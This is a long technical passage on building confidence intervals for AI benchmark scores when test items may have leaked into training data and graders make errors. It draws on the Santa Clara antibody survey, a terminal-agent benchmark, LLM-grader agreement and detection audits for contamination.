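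A tester can also intersect two intervals for the same true score if their error rates add up to no more than the total allowed. Suppose the company commissions 200 new tasks of the same kind, keeps them offline so that none can leak, and the model passes 126 of them, or 63%. For the intersection to have 95% coverage, each interval needs 97.5%. For the new tasks, that means 2.24 standard errors to either side of 63%, or 0.553 to 0.707. The old test's interval of 0.601 to 0.749 already qualifies because it covers the true score 97.5% of the time, even though it covers the whole band only 95% of the time. The intersection runs from 0.601 to 0.707. Each interval misses the true score at most 2.5% of the time, so the intersection misses it at most 5% of the time.

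This intersection is 10.6 points wide, while either test alone would give a 95% interval about 13.4 points wide. The narrower range is justified because the second test added information about θ. The faulty overlap at the start added none, since both of its ranges came from the same 360 passes.

### Choosing the tightest of several bounds

A tester may have several upper bounds on the same true score, perhaps from different subsets of tasks or different arguments about leaks. If all of them are valid, the smallest is the most informative. But each is an estimate, so a tester who reports the smallest is likely to report one that is low by chance.

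Suppose five independent tests each estimate an upper bound whose real value is 0.708, with a standard error of 0.021. The smallest estimate will be 0.684 on average and will fall below 0.708 in 97% of cases. Similarly, the largest of several estimated lower bounds tends to be too high, so the reported band is too narrow at both ends. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, a 2024 paper on causal inference, mentions a second fault, that the standard error of the selected bound leaves out the uncertainty in the other bounds.

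*Intersection Bounds* (Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen, 2009) corrects both faults by adding a multiple of each upper bound's standard error to that bound before taking the smallest. The multiplier depends on the number of bounds. With five independent bounds, adding 2.32 standard errors to each gives a 95% upper limit, whereas a single bound would need only 1.645. Adding 1.13 standard errors to each of the five gives an estimate that is at or above the true bound at least half the time. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) uses this correction for its own bounds.

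The correction also prevents imprecise bounds from being selected by luck. Suppose one upper bound is 0.70 with a standard error of 0.02 and another is 0.68 with a standard error of 0.06. The second is smaller, but adding 1.96 standard errors raises them to 0.74 and 0.80, so the first is selected. Chernozhukov and colleagues ran into this problem with US data on wages and schooling. Their estimated bound was lowest among people with very high scores on an aptitude test, where it was also least precise, and the correction moved the minimum a long way.

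The corner calculation for c and h avoids this bias because it takes the widest result over all allowed pairs. Choosing among the pairs can therefore make the bounds too wide but not too narrow.

A related problem arises if a company tests several models, picks the one with the highest lower bound, and publishes an ordinary interval for it. Han and McCloskey (2026) simulated a similar choice among eight policies for schooling and job training in *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters*. Conventional 95% intervals for the chosen policy contained the true value in 66% of repeats in one simulation and 88% in another. Their corrected intervals contained it in 94% or 95%. A simple precaution is to choose the model on one set of tasks and calculate its interval on another.

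### When the ranges are estimates too

So far the ranges for c and h have been fixed. If the auditors estimated them from a sample of tasks, as in the antibody survey in the next section, the ranges can also fail to contain the true values, and the 5% error allowance must also cover that risk.

The usual solution is to split the 5% error allowance between the ranges for c and h and the sampling error in p. Suppose the auditors' procedure produces ranges that contain the real c and h together 99% of the time. That leaves 4% for the sampling error. A 96% sampling interval extends 2.05 standard errors to either side of p, from 0.679 to 0.761, and the score equation turns it into an interval for θ from 0.598 to 0.751. This interval is wrong only if the ranges or the sampling interval miss the real values, which happens at most 5% of the time. That limit holds even if the ranges and the sampling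 interval rely on some of the same tasks.

The split adds only 0.5 points to the interval's width here, but the ranges get wider as the auditors demand more confidence. The tester should choose the split before seeing the results, since trying several and keeping the narrowest interval would invalidate the guarantee. It is also safest to avoid the 1.645 shortcut, because its justification treats the ranges as fixed.

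Many ranges don't come from a sample. If "between 5% and 20%" is an expert's judgement, there is no error rate to put in the budget. The 95% confidence level then applies only if the judgement is right, and the report should include that condition.

If the tester drops the ranges and estimates contamination from the test data instead, the interval may narrow very slowly as questions are added. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2026) shows this even in a favourable case, the average of normally distributed measurements, some of which are missing. If a fixed share is missing at random and the analyst knows this, the interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. If the analyst has to allow for unknown shares of missing data, including some missing for reasons related to the values, the width shrinks only in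 proportion to 1/√(log n). Going from 500 observations to 50,000 would make the first interval ten times shorter but the second only about a quarter shorter. Pass/fail marks contain even less information, because a spurious pass looks the same as an earned one.

### Small tests, grouped tasks and repeated runs

All these intervals start from a sampling interval for p, so any fault in it carries over to the interval for θ. The usual formula, p ± 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated benchmarks with known true pass rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a common alternative that resamples the data, also gave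 poor coverage.

The failure is most obvious when a model passes every task. With 20 passes on 20 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 1 to 1. The Wilson interval (1927) avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate pass rate instead of the observed one, then including every candidate compatible with the observed score. Here it runs from 0.839 to 1. The Clopper–Pearson interval (1934) avoids it by using exact binomial probabilities, and runs from 0.832 to 1. If c·h is as high as 0.20, these lower limits become true scores of 0.799 and 0.789.

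Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval because the Clopper–Pearson interval is usually wider than necessary. But Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true pass rate, while Wilson's coverage is only approximately 95%, so Clopper–Pearson seems the better choice for a safety limit. The choice makes little difference on the 500-question test. The Wilson interval for p is 0.679 to 0.758, which gives 0.599 to 0.747 for θ.

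The Imbens–Manski interval also loses most of its benefit on small tests. If a model passes 18 of 25 tasks, the score is again 0.72 and the band is unchanged, but the band is only half a standard error wide, and C rises to about 1.76. A tester with so few tasks may as well use the ordinary 95% interval.

Grouped tasks increase sampling error more than small samples do. If 500 tasks come from 50 software projects with 10 tasks each, a model that understands one project will tend to pass several of its tasks. For equal groups of m tasks whose marks have correlation g, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)g). With m = 10 and g = 0.2, the factor is 1.67, and the interval for θ widens from 0.601–0.749 to 0.568–0.777. Leaks can strengthen the correlation, since one published repository may contain the fixes for all its tasks.

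Repeated runs need the same treatment. Four runs on each of 500 tasks produce 2,000 marks, and treating them as independent would halve the standard error from 0.020 to 0.010. But if the model gets the same result on a given task every time, the extra runs add no information and the standard error is still 0.020. For this reason, *evalci*, a Python library for analysing evaluations, works from a table of individual items. According to its documentation paper, correct standard errors for repeated runs can be more than three times the naive ones.

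With only a few groups, even the grouped standard error is unreliable. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled differences in difficulty between groups had correct coverage at every sample size.

### Putting a prior on c and h

Given that success, the tester might treat the leak rates in a Bayesian way too. The tester would assign probabilities to the values in the ranges, called a prior, rather than allowing them all equally, and combine the prior with the test results to get a probability distribution for θ.

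Suppose every c between 0.05 and 0.20 is equally likely, every h between 0.80 and 1.00 is equally likely, and the two are independent. With 360 passes out of 500, the middle 95% of the distribution for θ runs from about 0.63 to 0.73. That range is about 10 points wide, compared with 13.4 for the Imbens–Manski interval.

There is a good case for putting a prior on the rates. The lower end of the band requires both rates to be at their maximum. An auditor may have sound reasons to think that unlikely, and can express them in a prior but not in a range. A prior also lets the tester state the probability that θ is above 0.70, which is often what a decision-maker wants to know. With several uncertain rates instead of two, it becomes even less plausible that all of them are at their worst values at once.

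The data can't correct the prior on c and h. A prior on p matters little after 500 tasks because the results outweigh it, which is why Bayesian intervals did well in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations. But every pair of c and h in the ranges can produce a pass rate of 0.72, so the score is almost no evidence of which pair is right. A developer who believes c is near 0.05 will put θ near 0.71, a critic who believes c is near 0.20 will put θ near 0.66, and a million more tasks would not make their estimates agree.

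The extra precision therefore comes from the prior. With unlimited tasks, the 95% interval from the flat prior would be 0.657 to 0.706, which is inside the band and excludes true scores that fit the data perfectly. Molinari reports a general result by Moon and Schorfheide that Bayesian intervals end up inside the band, and so are too narrow to achieve their stated coverage. In the 500-task example, if θ were 0.65, the Bayesian interval would contain it only about 80% of the time. *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* (2016) found a similar shortfall in simulations with a narrow band, where intervals that took the middle 90% of the simulated distribution contained the whole band only about 66% of the time.

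A flat prior isn't neutral either, because if c and h are each equally likely to be anywhere in their ranges, their product is more likely to be near the middle of the band than near its ends, 0.04 and 0.20.

Kitagawa and Giacomini, whose work Molinari also describes, propose a compromise. The tester uses one prior for p, which the data can correct, and every possible prior within the known ranges for c and h, which the data cannot correct. Averaging over the distribution of p then gives estimates of θ from 0.649 to 0.707, almost the same as the original band. For a published score, the interval based on ranges seems the better main result, because readers who disagree about c can all use it. A tester with evidence about which leak rates are likely can also report the Bayesian interval and state the prior.

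### A procedure for combining the two errors

1. Before looking at the score, write down the ranges for c and h and the evidence for them. Decide whether leaks can be assumed to be unrelated to difficulty. If not, use the wider bounds that do without this assumption.
2. Divide the 5% error allowance. If the ranges are fixed, all of it goes to the sampling error in p. If they come from a sample, reserve part of it for them, for example 1%.
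3. Calculate the sampling interval for p at the remaining confidence level. Use Wilson or Clopper–Pearson if there are fewer than a few hundred tasks or if the score is close to 0 or 1. Treat related tasks, and repeated runs of one task, as groups.
4. Put the lower limit for p into the score equation with the largest c·h, and the upper limit with the smallest. If the equation uses s, try all four corners at both limits and keep the smallest and largest results.
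5. If the ranges are fixed, only the one true score matters, and the band is at least two standard errors wide, a 90% sampling interval in step 3 is enough. For a narrower band, solve Imbens and Manski's equation or keep the 95% interval.
6. Cut the result off at 0 and 1. If nothing is left, at least one assumption is probably false.
7. Intersect the result with another interval only if both are for the same true score and their error rates add up to no more than 5%.
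8. Publish the observed score, the number of tasks, the ranges, the band without sampling error and the final interval. For the example, these are 0.72, 500 tasks, c from 0.05 to 0.20, h from 0.80 to 1.00, a band of 0.650 to 0.708, and a final interval of 0.601 to 0.749, or 0.609 to 0.743 for the true score alone.

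## The Santa Clara antibody survey and an agent benchmark with an imperfect grader

For the 500-question test, the ranges for the contamination rates were given. In practice, testers often get a range for the false-positive rate, f, by running the test or grader on cases whose true status they know. If there are few such cases, the range is wide, and false positives alone might account for all of a low observed rate. The best-known example is a 2020 survey of coronavirus antibodies.

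### Two false positives among 401 samples

In early April 2020, a Stanford team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, a sign of past infection. Fifty people (1.5%) tested positive. After weighting the results to match the county's population, the team estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of reported cases. This implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, compared with estimates of 0.5% to 1% from areas with outbreaks.

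The team had checked the test on 401 blood samples known to be negative, and 2 came out positive (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020, *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*). If f was exactly 2/401, or 0.5%, about 16 of the 50 positives in the survey were false.

But two false positives are too few to determine f that precisely. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (Toulis, 2020) gives the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval as 0.06% to 1.79%. The upper limit is higher than the survey's raw positive rate. With f = 1.5%, the test would produce about 50 positives among 3,330 people who had never had the virus. Such a test would show two or fewer false positives in 401 samples about 6% of the time, which is unlikely but doesn't rule out f = 1.5%.

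The data were therefore consistent with almost no infections. The county already had about 1,200 confirmed cases, and Gelman and Carpenter stress that nobody thought the true rate was zero. But the survey could not show that it was much higher.

### Correcting for errors in both directions

The first score equation assumes that the grader passes everything the model can solve. The antibody test did not detect every infection: of 122 samples from people known to have had the virus, 103 tested positive. Let Se, the sensitivity, be the chance that a true success is marked as one, which here means that a past infection gives a positive result. If θ is the share of people who have had the virus, the positive results consist of detected infections and false positives:

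p = Se·θ + f·(1 − θ)

Subtracting f from both sides gives p − f = θ(Se − f), so

θ = (p − f)/(Se − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper. If Se = 1, it becomes (p − f)/(1 − f), which is the contamination formula with f = c·h.

For Santa Clara, p = 1.50%, f = 0.50% and Se = 84.4%, so θ is 1.2%. That means about 40 of the 3,330 people had been infected, and the test detected 34 of them. The other 16 positives were false positives among the remaining 3,290 people.

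As before, θ falls as f rises. It also falls as Se rises, because the test misses fewer infections, so the lowest θ comes from the highest f and Se. In this survey f matters far more. With Se fixed, θ ranges from 0 to 1.7% as f moves across its exact interval. With f fixed, θ falls only from 1.3% to 1.1% as Se rises from 77% to 90%.

The survey's first version combined the sampling errors in p, f and Se with a normal approximation. DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence*, calculate that this method gives an interval of 0.3% to 2.2%. In their simulations, such intervals contained the true rate about 90% of the time instead of 95%. They also tried a cruder method, which takes an exact interval for each of the three rates and puts the endpoints that give the lowest and highest results into the formula. Intervals from this method almost always contained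 the true rate in simulations. For the survey, the upper end is 2.8%. They print 0.1% as the lower end, but the formula gives 0, because the upper limit for f is above the lower limit for p.

### What more validation data settled

The Stanford team revised its analysis by pooling validation results from several sources. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) reports 3,324 known negatives in the pooled data, about eight times as many as before. In the published version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), the interval for f is 0.3% to 0.8%, well below the raw positive rate, so zero infections is no longer consistent with the data. The estimate for the people tested was still 1.2% (interval 0.7% to 1.8%). Weighting for the county's population raised it to 2.8% (interval 1.3% to 4.2%).

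Pooling assumes that the test has the same error rates in every laboratory. Gelman and Carpenter objected that the false-positive rates in the 13 studies of known negatives, which the revised preprint had pooled, differed by more than chance would explain. They let each study have its own error rates, drawn from a common distribution. With weak assumptions about how much the rates vary, their interval was 0 to 16%. The upper end was high because only three studies had measured sensitivity, too few to rule out that the test had missed most infections in Santa Clara. When they assumed that the rates vary less, the interval was 0.1% to 2.1%. Gelman's earlier blog post, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), had given an interval of 0.3% to 2.4%.

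These reanalyses seem more credible than the pooled interval because the survey's f was the rate for one set of test kits under one set of conditions. Thousands of samples tested elsewhere give a precise average for f but don't show how far Santa Clara's f was from that average.

The survey also recruited its participants through Facebook, and correcting for test errors cannot account for who chose to respond. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, show how much uncertainty untested people can add, using official infection tests in Illinois, New York and Italy rather than antibody surveys. At most 1.7% of the population in each place had taken a test. Manski and Molinari assumed that every positive result was correct and that untested people were no more likely to have the virus than tested people. Even with these assumptions, they could only bound the infection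 rate between 0.1% and 51.7% in Illinois, 0.8% and 64.5% in New York, and 0.3% and 51.0% in Italy.

### A benchmark of terminal agents

The same correction works for a benchmark whose grader makes mistakes. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 3,000 tasks from 500 existing programs, many of them scientific. In each task, an agent working from a command line sees examples of a program's inputs and outputs and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The grader then compares the two programs' outputs on hidden inputs.

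Qwen3.8-Max solved 685 of the 2,978 tasks with a recorded run, or 23.0%. Li and colleagues report 22.8% because they count the 22 missing runs as failures. If all 22 had been passes, the figure would be 23.6%. To check the grader, people reviewed 100 valid and 100 invalid outputs without seeing its verdicts. The grader had accepted 2 of the invalid outputs and rejected 2 of the valid ones.

Taking both error rates as exactly 2% gives θ = (0.230 − 0.02)/(0.98 − 0.02), or 21.9%. But the exact 95% interval for 2 in 100 is 0.24% to 7.04%, so f could be as high as 7.04%, and Se could be anywhere from 92.96% to 99.76%. The corners give

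lowest θ = (0.230 − 0.0704)/(0.9976 − 0.0704) = 17.2%

highest θ = (0.230 − 0.0024)/(0.9296 − 0.0024) = 24.5%

This band is 7.3 points wide. The sampling error in the score is only ±1.5 points if the tasks are independent. Each original program supplied six tasks, so they are not quite independent, but even if all six always passed or failed together, the sampling error would be ±3.7 points. If we treat the tasks as independent and split the 5% error allowance equally between p, f and Se, the interval for θ is 14.0% to 27.0%.

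A larger review of the grader would therefore help more than adding tasks. If reviewers had checked 1,000 outputs of each kind and found 20 errors in each, the band would have run from 20.8% to 22.8%. Even the claim that the model can solve a fifth of the tasks is uncertain, because its breakdown point is an f of 3.8% (with Se = 1), well within the range consistent with the actual review.

### Why low scores are the most fragile

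As on the 500-question test, false positives matter more for weak models, while false negatives matter more for strong ones because they come from tasks the model can solve. The table applies the error rates from the terminal-agent review to four possible scores, varying one rate at a time and keeping the other at 2%.

| Observed score | θ as f varies from 0.24% to 7.04% | θ as Se varies from 92.96% to 99.76% |
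|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 to 4.9% | 3.1% to 3.3% |
| 23% | 17.5% to 23.3% | 21.5% to 23.1% |
| 50% | 47.2% to 50.9% | 49.1% to 52.8% |
| 90% | 91.2% to 91.8% | 90.0% to 96.7% |

Uncertainty about f hardly matters when the score is 90%, but when the score is 5%, it leaves open whether the agent has any ability at all. For the same reason, Toulis estimated the infection rate in New York state at 13% to 17% but could only say that California's was between 0 and 2%.

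Li and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 of their tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20%, and the other seven scored between 2% and 6%. All seven scores are below 7.04%, the upper limit for f, so based on the review of the grader, any one of these models could have solved nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead is more certain. Ignoring sampling error, its true score is between 14.0% and 21.3%, and none of the others can have a true score above 6.2%.

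Low scores are common on new benchmarks and on tests of dangerous capabilities, which are often used to find out whether a model can do the task at all. An f of a few percent would be harmless on an easier test, but here it can determine the answer.

### Do the error rates carry over to real runs?

These calculations assume that the grader errs as often on real runs as on the reviewed cases. There are reasons to doubt this for the terminal-agent benchmark, some suggesting that the grader errs more often on real runs and others that it errs less often.

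Li and colleagues made the reviewed outputs by altering correct ones, some harmlessly and some not, rather than taking them from agents. Real failures are often much cruder. Of the 2,781 runs that left a working program, 1,591 gave the same output for different hidden inputs, which a grader should rarely accept. For failures like these, f is probably well below 2%.

But the review only checked whether the grader compares outputs correctly. The average task has 2.8 hidden inputs, so a program can match on all of them and still be wrong on others. The figure of 2 in 100 leaves out such passes. They should count as errors if θ is the share of programs the model can reproduce in general, but not if θ is the share it can reproduce on the inputs tested.

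Correct programs may also fail more often than the review suggests, because a run passes only if the grader accepts every hidden output. If each reviewed case represents one output and the errors are independent, a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each output becomes a 5.9% chance of failing a correct program on a task with three hidden inputs.

The measured rate also depends on how the cases were chosen. During development, the grader accepted none of 28,808 invalid outputs. After freezing the grader, the developers tried new kinds of errors, and it accepted 3 of 800. It also accepted 2 of the 100 invalid outputs that people labelled. The exact upper limits for f from these three checks are about 0.01%, 1.1% and 7.0%. The first is too low because the developers used those cases to set the grader's tolerances. Choosing between the other two is harder because the second check has more cases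 but the third has better labels. Even the human labels were uncertain, since the two reviewers initially disagreed on 8 of the 200 cases, twice the number of errors they were measuring.

Averages can also hide differences between types of task. The frozen grader wrongly rejected 6 of the 400 valid outputs used to check it, and all six were among the 24 three-dimensional shapes. Shapes made up 6% of those valid outputs but only 2% of the benchmark's tasks.

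WebVoyager's grader, an early one for web agents, agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks when its developers validated it. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that its false-positive rate was at least 45% on their own collection of runs. Agreement is not the same measure as f, and they ran the grader with a different language model, but anyone who had inferred from the early result that f was about 15% would have greatly underestimated it for these runs. They also found a rate of at least 22% for another grader, WebJudge, and 1% to 8% for their own.

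The safest approach is to review a random sample of the model's actual passes and failures. If r is the unearned share of the passes and m is the share of failures that were really correct, then

θ = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)·m

Suppose reviewers checked 100 of Qwen3.8-Max's passes and 100 of its failures and found two mistakes in each group. The exact limits for r and m would put θ between 21.6% and 28.4%. This range is about as wide as the earlier one but does not depend on constructed cases resembling real ones. However, r and m change with the model's ability, so each new model needs its own review.

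### Several language-model graders

Many benchmarks use a language model as the grader. Evaluators may add a second and third model, or ask the same one several times, hoping the errors will cancel out. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that if the graders' errors can depend on each other in any way, the votes alone cannot rule out any θ from 0 to 1, since they might be unrelated to the truth. An interval with guaranteed 95% coverage would have to run from 0 to 1 in at least 90% of repeats.

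Older methods avoid this by assuming that graders err independently, but language models often share training data. Chen and colleagues examined 1,000 responses that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude-2 and human experts had each labelled as toxic or non-toxic. The three models wrongly flagged 12.9%, 15.1% and 13.7% of the non-toxic responses. If their errors had been independent, all three would have flagged 0.27% of the non-toxic responses. All three flagged 4.3%, 16 times as many. A benchmark that counted a pass only when three such graders agreed could therefore have a much higher f than its designers expected.

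What does narrow θ is a limit on each grader's error rates, taken from cases with known answers. If f is at most F and Se is at least a, Chen and colleagues show that

(p − F)/(1 − F) ≤ θ ≤ p/a

The contamination formula with the highest possible f gives the lower bound, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with no false positives and the lowest possible Se gives the upper bound. These bounds hold however the errors depend on each other. For the terminal-agent benchmark, they give a range of 17.2% to 24.7%, almost the same as before.

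On the toxicity data, GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses. The validation labels limited its f to at most 17.7% and its Se to at least 75.5%, so between 46.8% and 74.4% of the responses were toxic. The true figure was 65.0%. The other two models' ranges contained all of GPT-4's, so adding them did not narrow the result. Chen and colleagues note that a full guarantee would need a separate sample for setting the limits.

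Combining the graders carelessly can even widen the band. If Chen and colleagues had known only the number of votes for each response, and not which models cast them, the band would have been 30.8% to 78.8%. Only vote counts had been stored for a larger set of 28,194 responses. Even treating the error rates as exactly known, they could conclude only that at least 55.4% of those responses were toxic.

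## How a range for the contamination rate is obtained: detection audits and planted test items

In the antibody survey and the terminal-agent benchmark, the range for f came from cases with known answers. A range for the leak rate, c, is harder to get because leaked items aren't labelled. Auditors who have the training data can search it for the test items. Auditors without the data must look for signs in the model's behaviour that it was trained on those items. Developers can also plant some test items in the training data and measure the effect.

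### Searching web text for the test

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *Infini-gram mini*, a search engine for exact matches in 46 terabytes of web text, and used it to check 24 benchmarks. Their program cuts each question (or, for reading tests, the passage) into overlapping strings of 50 characters and counts how many occur in the text. A question is "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings occur there and "suspicious" if between 20% and 80% do. Their public *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* page lists the dirty rates for eight collections of text. The table shows the rates for four benchmarks in DCLM-baseline, a filtered training set, and in three successive web crawls from 2025.

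| Benchmark | DCLM-baseline | Crawl 2025-18 | Crawl 2025-21 | Crawl 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 28.4% | 11.5% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 40.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| AIME 2024 (30 contest problems) | 0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.4% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 7.3% |

The GSM8K rate rose from 0.7% to 74.2% from one crawl to the next, then fell to 7.3%. A single source can strongly affect these rates. Xu and colleagues traced most of the dirty GSM8K questions in an earlier crawl to one dataset on Hugging Face. The rates describe what was on the web, so they are a guide to c only for a model trained on that text without further filtering.

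The measured contamination rate depends as much on the matching rule as on the corpus. In DCLM-baseline, none of the 1,000 sampled questions from the commonsense test HellaSwag are dirty, but 341 are suspicious, so lowering the threshold from 80% to 20% would raise the rate from zero to 34%. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) compared four overlap rules on 13 benchmarks and found that rules that required a match of more than eight tokens (words or pieces of words), or that ignored strings occurring only once in the training data, missed leaks that seemed to have raised scores.

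Some developers publish contamination as a share of training documents rather than test items. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, puts the highest rate in any part of the training data at 0.026%. This figure places almost no limit on c, because in a corpus of a billion documents, 500 matching ones would be enough to leak an entire 500-item test.

### Why overlap is not a limit on what helped the model

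An overlap count can be too low because it misses reworded items. *K2-Horizon* states that its scan for matching runs of eight tokens will not find paraphrases or translations. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for passages that set the same task in different words in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had already filtered out overlaps. They searched all of the later-stage training data and 1% of the rest. They found at least one such passage for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in the harder CodeForces set. No standard filter they tested, including those of several AI companies, removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

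Training on leaked items can also raise a model's accuracy on items that did not leak. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. The model did not improve on a related benchmark, but the comparison is weak because it scored close to chance there. If the gain on unleaked items does not count as an improvement in the tested ability, every item on the benchmark may be contaminated, and a count of matching items gives no upper limit on c.

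The count can also be too high, because many matches do not help the model answer the item. In one 2025 crawl, Xu and colleagues found that 30% of the flagged items appeared without the correct answer and another 3% were coincidental matches. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that an overlap check flagged 52% of Natural Questions, a trivia benchmark, but that the overlap had virtually no effect on the score.

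The best evidence on what a leak does comes from *Hubble*, an experiment in which Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same text, except that one model in each pair was also trained on test items, each inserted between 1 and 256 times. A single copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks in models trained on 100 billion tokens. But when the copies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model had forgotten them. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that the number of copies also mattered for written solutions to maths problems, where scores rose sharply at around 100 copies and larger models gained more from the same number. Two models with the same c can therefore have very different values of h.

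One Hubble result also contradicts the assumption that leaks never lower a score, which seemed safe on the 500-question test. Hubble inserted some items from WinoGrande, a test of pronoun-like references, into the training data as multiple-choice questions, then tested the model on them in fill-in-the-blank format. The model did worse on these items than on unseen ones, and worse still when it had seen more copies. θ can therefore be higher than the observed score when the test format differs from the leaked one.

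### Do hard items leak more often?

The narrower bands on the 500-question test assume that leaks are unrelated to difficulty. There is little direct evidence on this, and it is mixed. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a reworded duplicate, which would put θ closer to the observed score. ARC, a set of school science questions, has an Easy part and a Challenge part, so comparing the two gives a rough test of whether leaks are related to difficulty. On the public monitor, the Challenge part has a higher dirty rate than the Easy part in three of the eight collections and a lower rate in the other five.

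On this evidence, I would not assume independence or a particular direction of dependence, so the wider bounds are safer unless auditors can check which items leaked.

### How small a leak can an audit detect?

When the training data are secret, auditors use detectors, which give each test item a score. The score can be, for example, the probability the model assigns to the item's wording, which tends to be higher for text from its training data. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran 335 such audits and got the right answer in only 201. One method raised false alarms when the comparison text differed in kind from the test items, and another needed more items than a benchmark contains.

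Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out in advance how small a leak an audit could find. They treat the benchmark as a mixture in which the model saw a share c of the items in training and did not see the rest. If unseen items have an average detector score of μ₀ and seen items an average of μ₁, the average over the benchmark is

(1 − c)·μ₀ + c·μ₁ = μ₀ + c·(μ₁ − μ₀)

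so a leak shifts the average by c times the gap between the two groups. The detector's efficacy, e, is the size of that gap divided by the standard deviation of the scores of unseen items. The average over m items has a standard error of one standard deviation divided by √m, so the leak shifts it by c·e·√m standard errors.

An audit that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm reports a leak when the average is at least 1.645 standard errors above μ₀. For an 80% chance of getting there (80% power), the real shift has to be another 0.841 standard errors larger, or 2.486 in total. The smallest detectable share is therefore about

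c = 2.486/(e·√m)

| Efficacy | 100 items | 400 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99% | 50% | 31% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 25% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 12% | 8% | 4% |

With an efficacy of 0.5 and 400 items, at least 25% of the benchmark must have leaked for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting the leak. This assumes that the auditors know μ₀ exactly. If they estimate it from 250 unseen items, the minimum leaked share rises to 40%.

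### From a null result to an upper limit

If this audit of 400 items finds nothing, the 95% upper limit for c is 33%. A leak of that size produces a shift of 3.29 standard errors, which the audit would miss only 5% of the time. An upper limit of 25% would be too low, because if exactly 25% of the benchmark had leaked, one audit in five would still find nothing.

The auditors can estimate c better by using the observed scores instead of only whether each score passed the threshold. They need two control groups of similar items, one that the model saw in training and one that it did not. Suppose the unseen controls average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the seen controls average 0.50, and the 400 benchmark items average 0.41. The benchmark average is a tenth of the way from the unseen average to the seen one, so the best estimate of c is 10%.

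The standard error of the benchmark average is 0.01, so the result is one standard error above the unseen average and the audit detects no leak. Adding 1.645 standard errors to 0.41 gives 0.426, which is 26% of the way from the unseen average to the seen average. If each control group also has 400 items, the uncertainty in their averages raises the 95% upper limit to about 31%, so almost a third of the benchmark could have leaked without the audit detecting it. On the 500-question test, raising the upper end for c from 0.20 to 0.31 would lower the bottom of the band from 0.650 to 0.594.

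That calculation relies on a normal approximation. Shihab and colleagues also give a lower limit for c that makes no assumption about the shape of the score distributions, as long as the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the auditors fixed the scoring method on other data. Let A, U and S be the average scores of the benchmark items, the unseen controls and the seen controls. For a group of n items, the margin of error is

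ε = √(ln(6/0.05)/(2n))

All three averages are within their margins of the true values at least 95% of the time. Whenever they are, c is at least

(A − U − ε_A − ε_U)/(S − U + ε_S + ε_U)

or zero if the top or bottom of this fraction is negative. Reversing the signs of the margins gives an upper limit:

(A − U + ε_A + ε_U)/(S − U − ε_S − ε_U)

If the denominator is zero or negative, the upper limit is 1. Both limits depend on the same three margins, so they form a range for c with at least 95% coverage.

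Making so few assumptions produces a very wide range. With 400 items in each group, every margin is 0.077, which is too large for a gap of only 0.10 between the seen and unseen controls, so the range for c runs from 0 to 1. Shihab and colleagues had the same problem with their lower limit, which was zero in all six set-ups they tried with 512 items. They calculate that showing a leak of 10% to 20% would take between about 3,500 and 79,000 items in each group. Auditors can learn nothing from a lower limit of zero, though they could trust one above zero.

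### Where the detection formula fails

The formula for the smallest detectable share also did badly in their tests. They used it to choose the number of items for 80% power in nine set-ups that passed their validity checks. It gave 14 to 72 items, but the actual power was 1% to 74%. They suspect the shortfall came from the normal approximation, which is poor for so few items, and an overly cautious significance test. Simulating the real test on the control data worked better, giving plans with 79% to 92% power in eight of the set-ups and no plan in the ninth.

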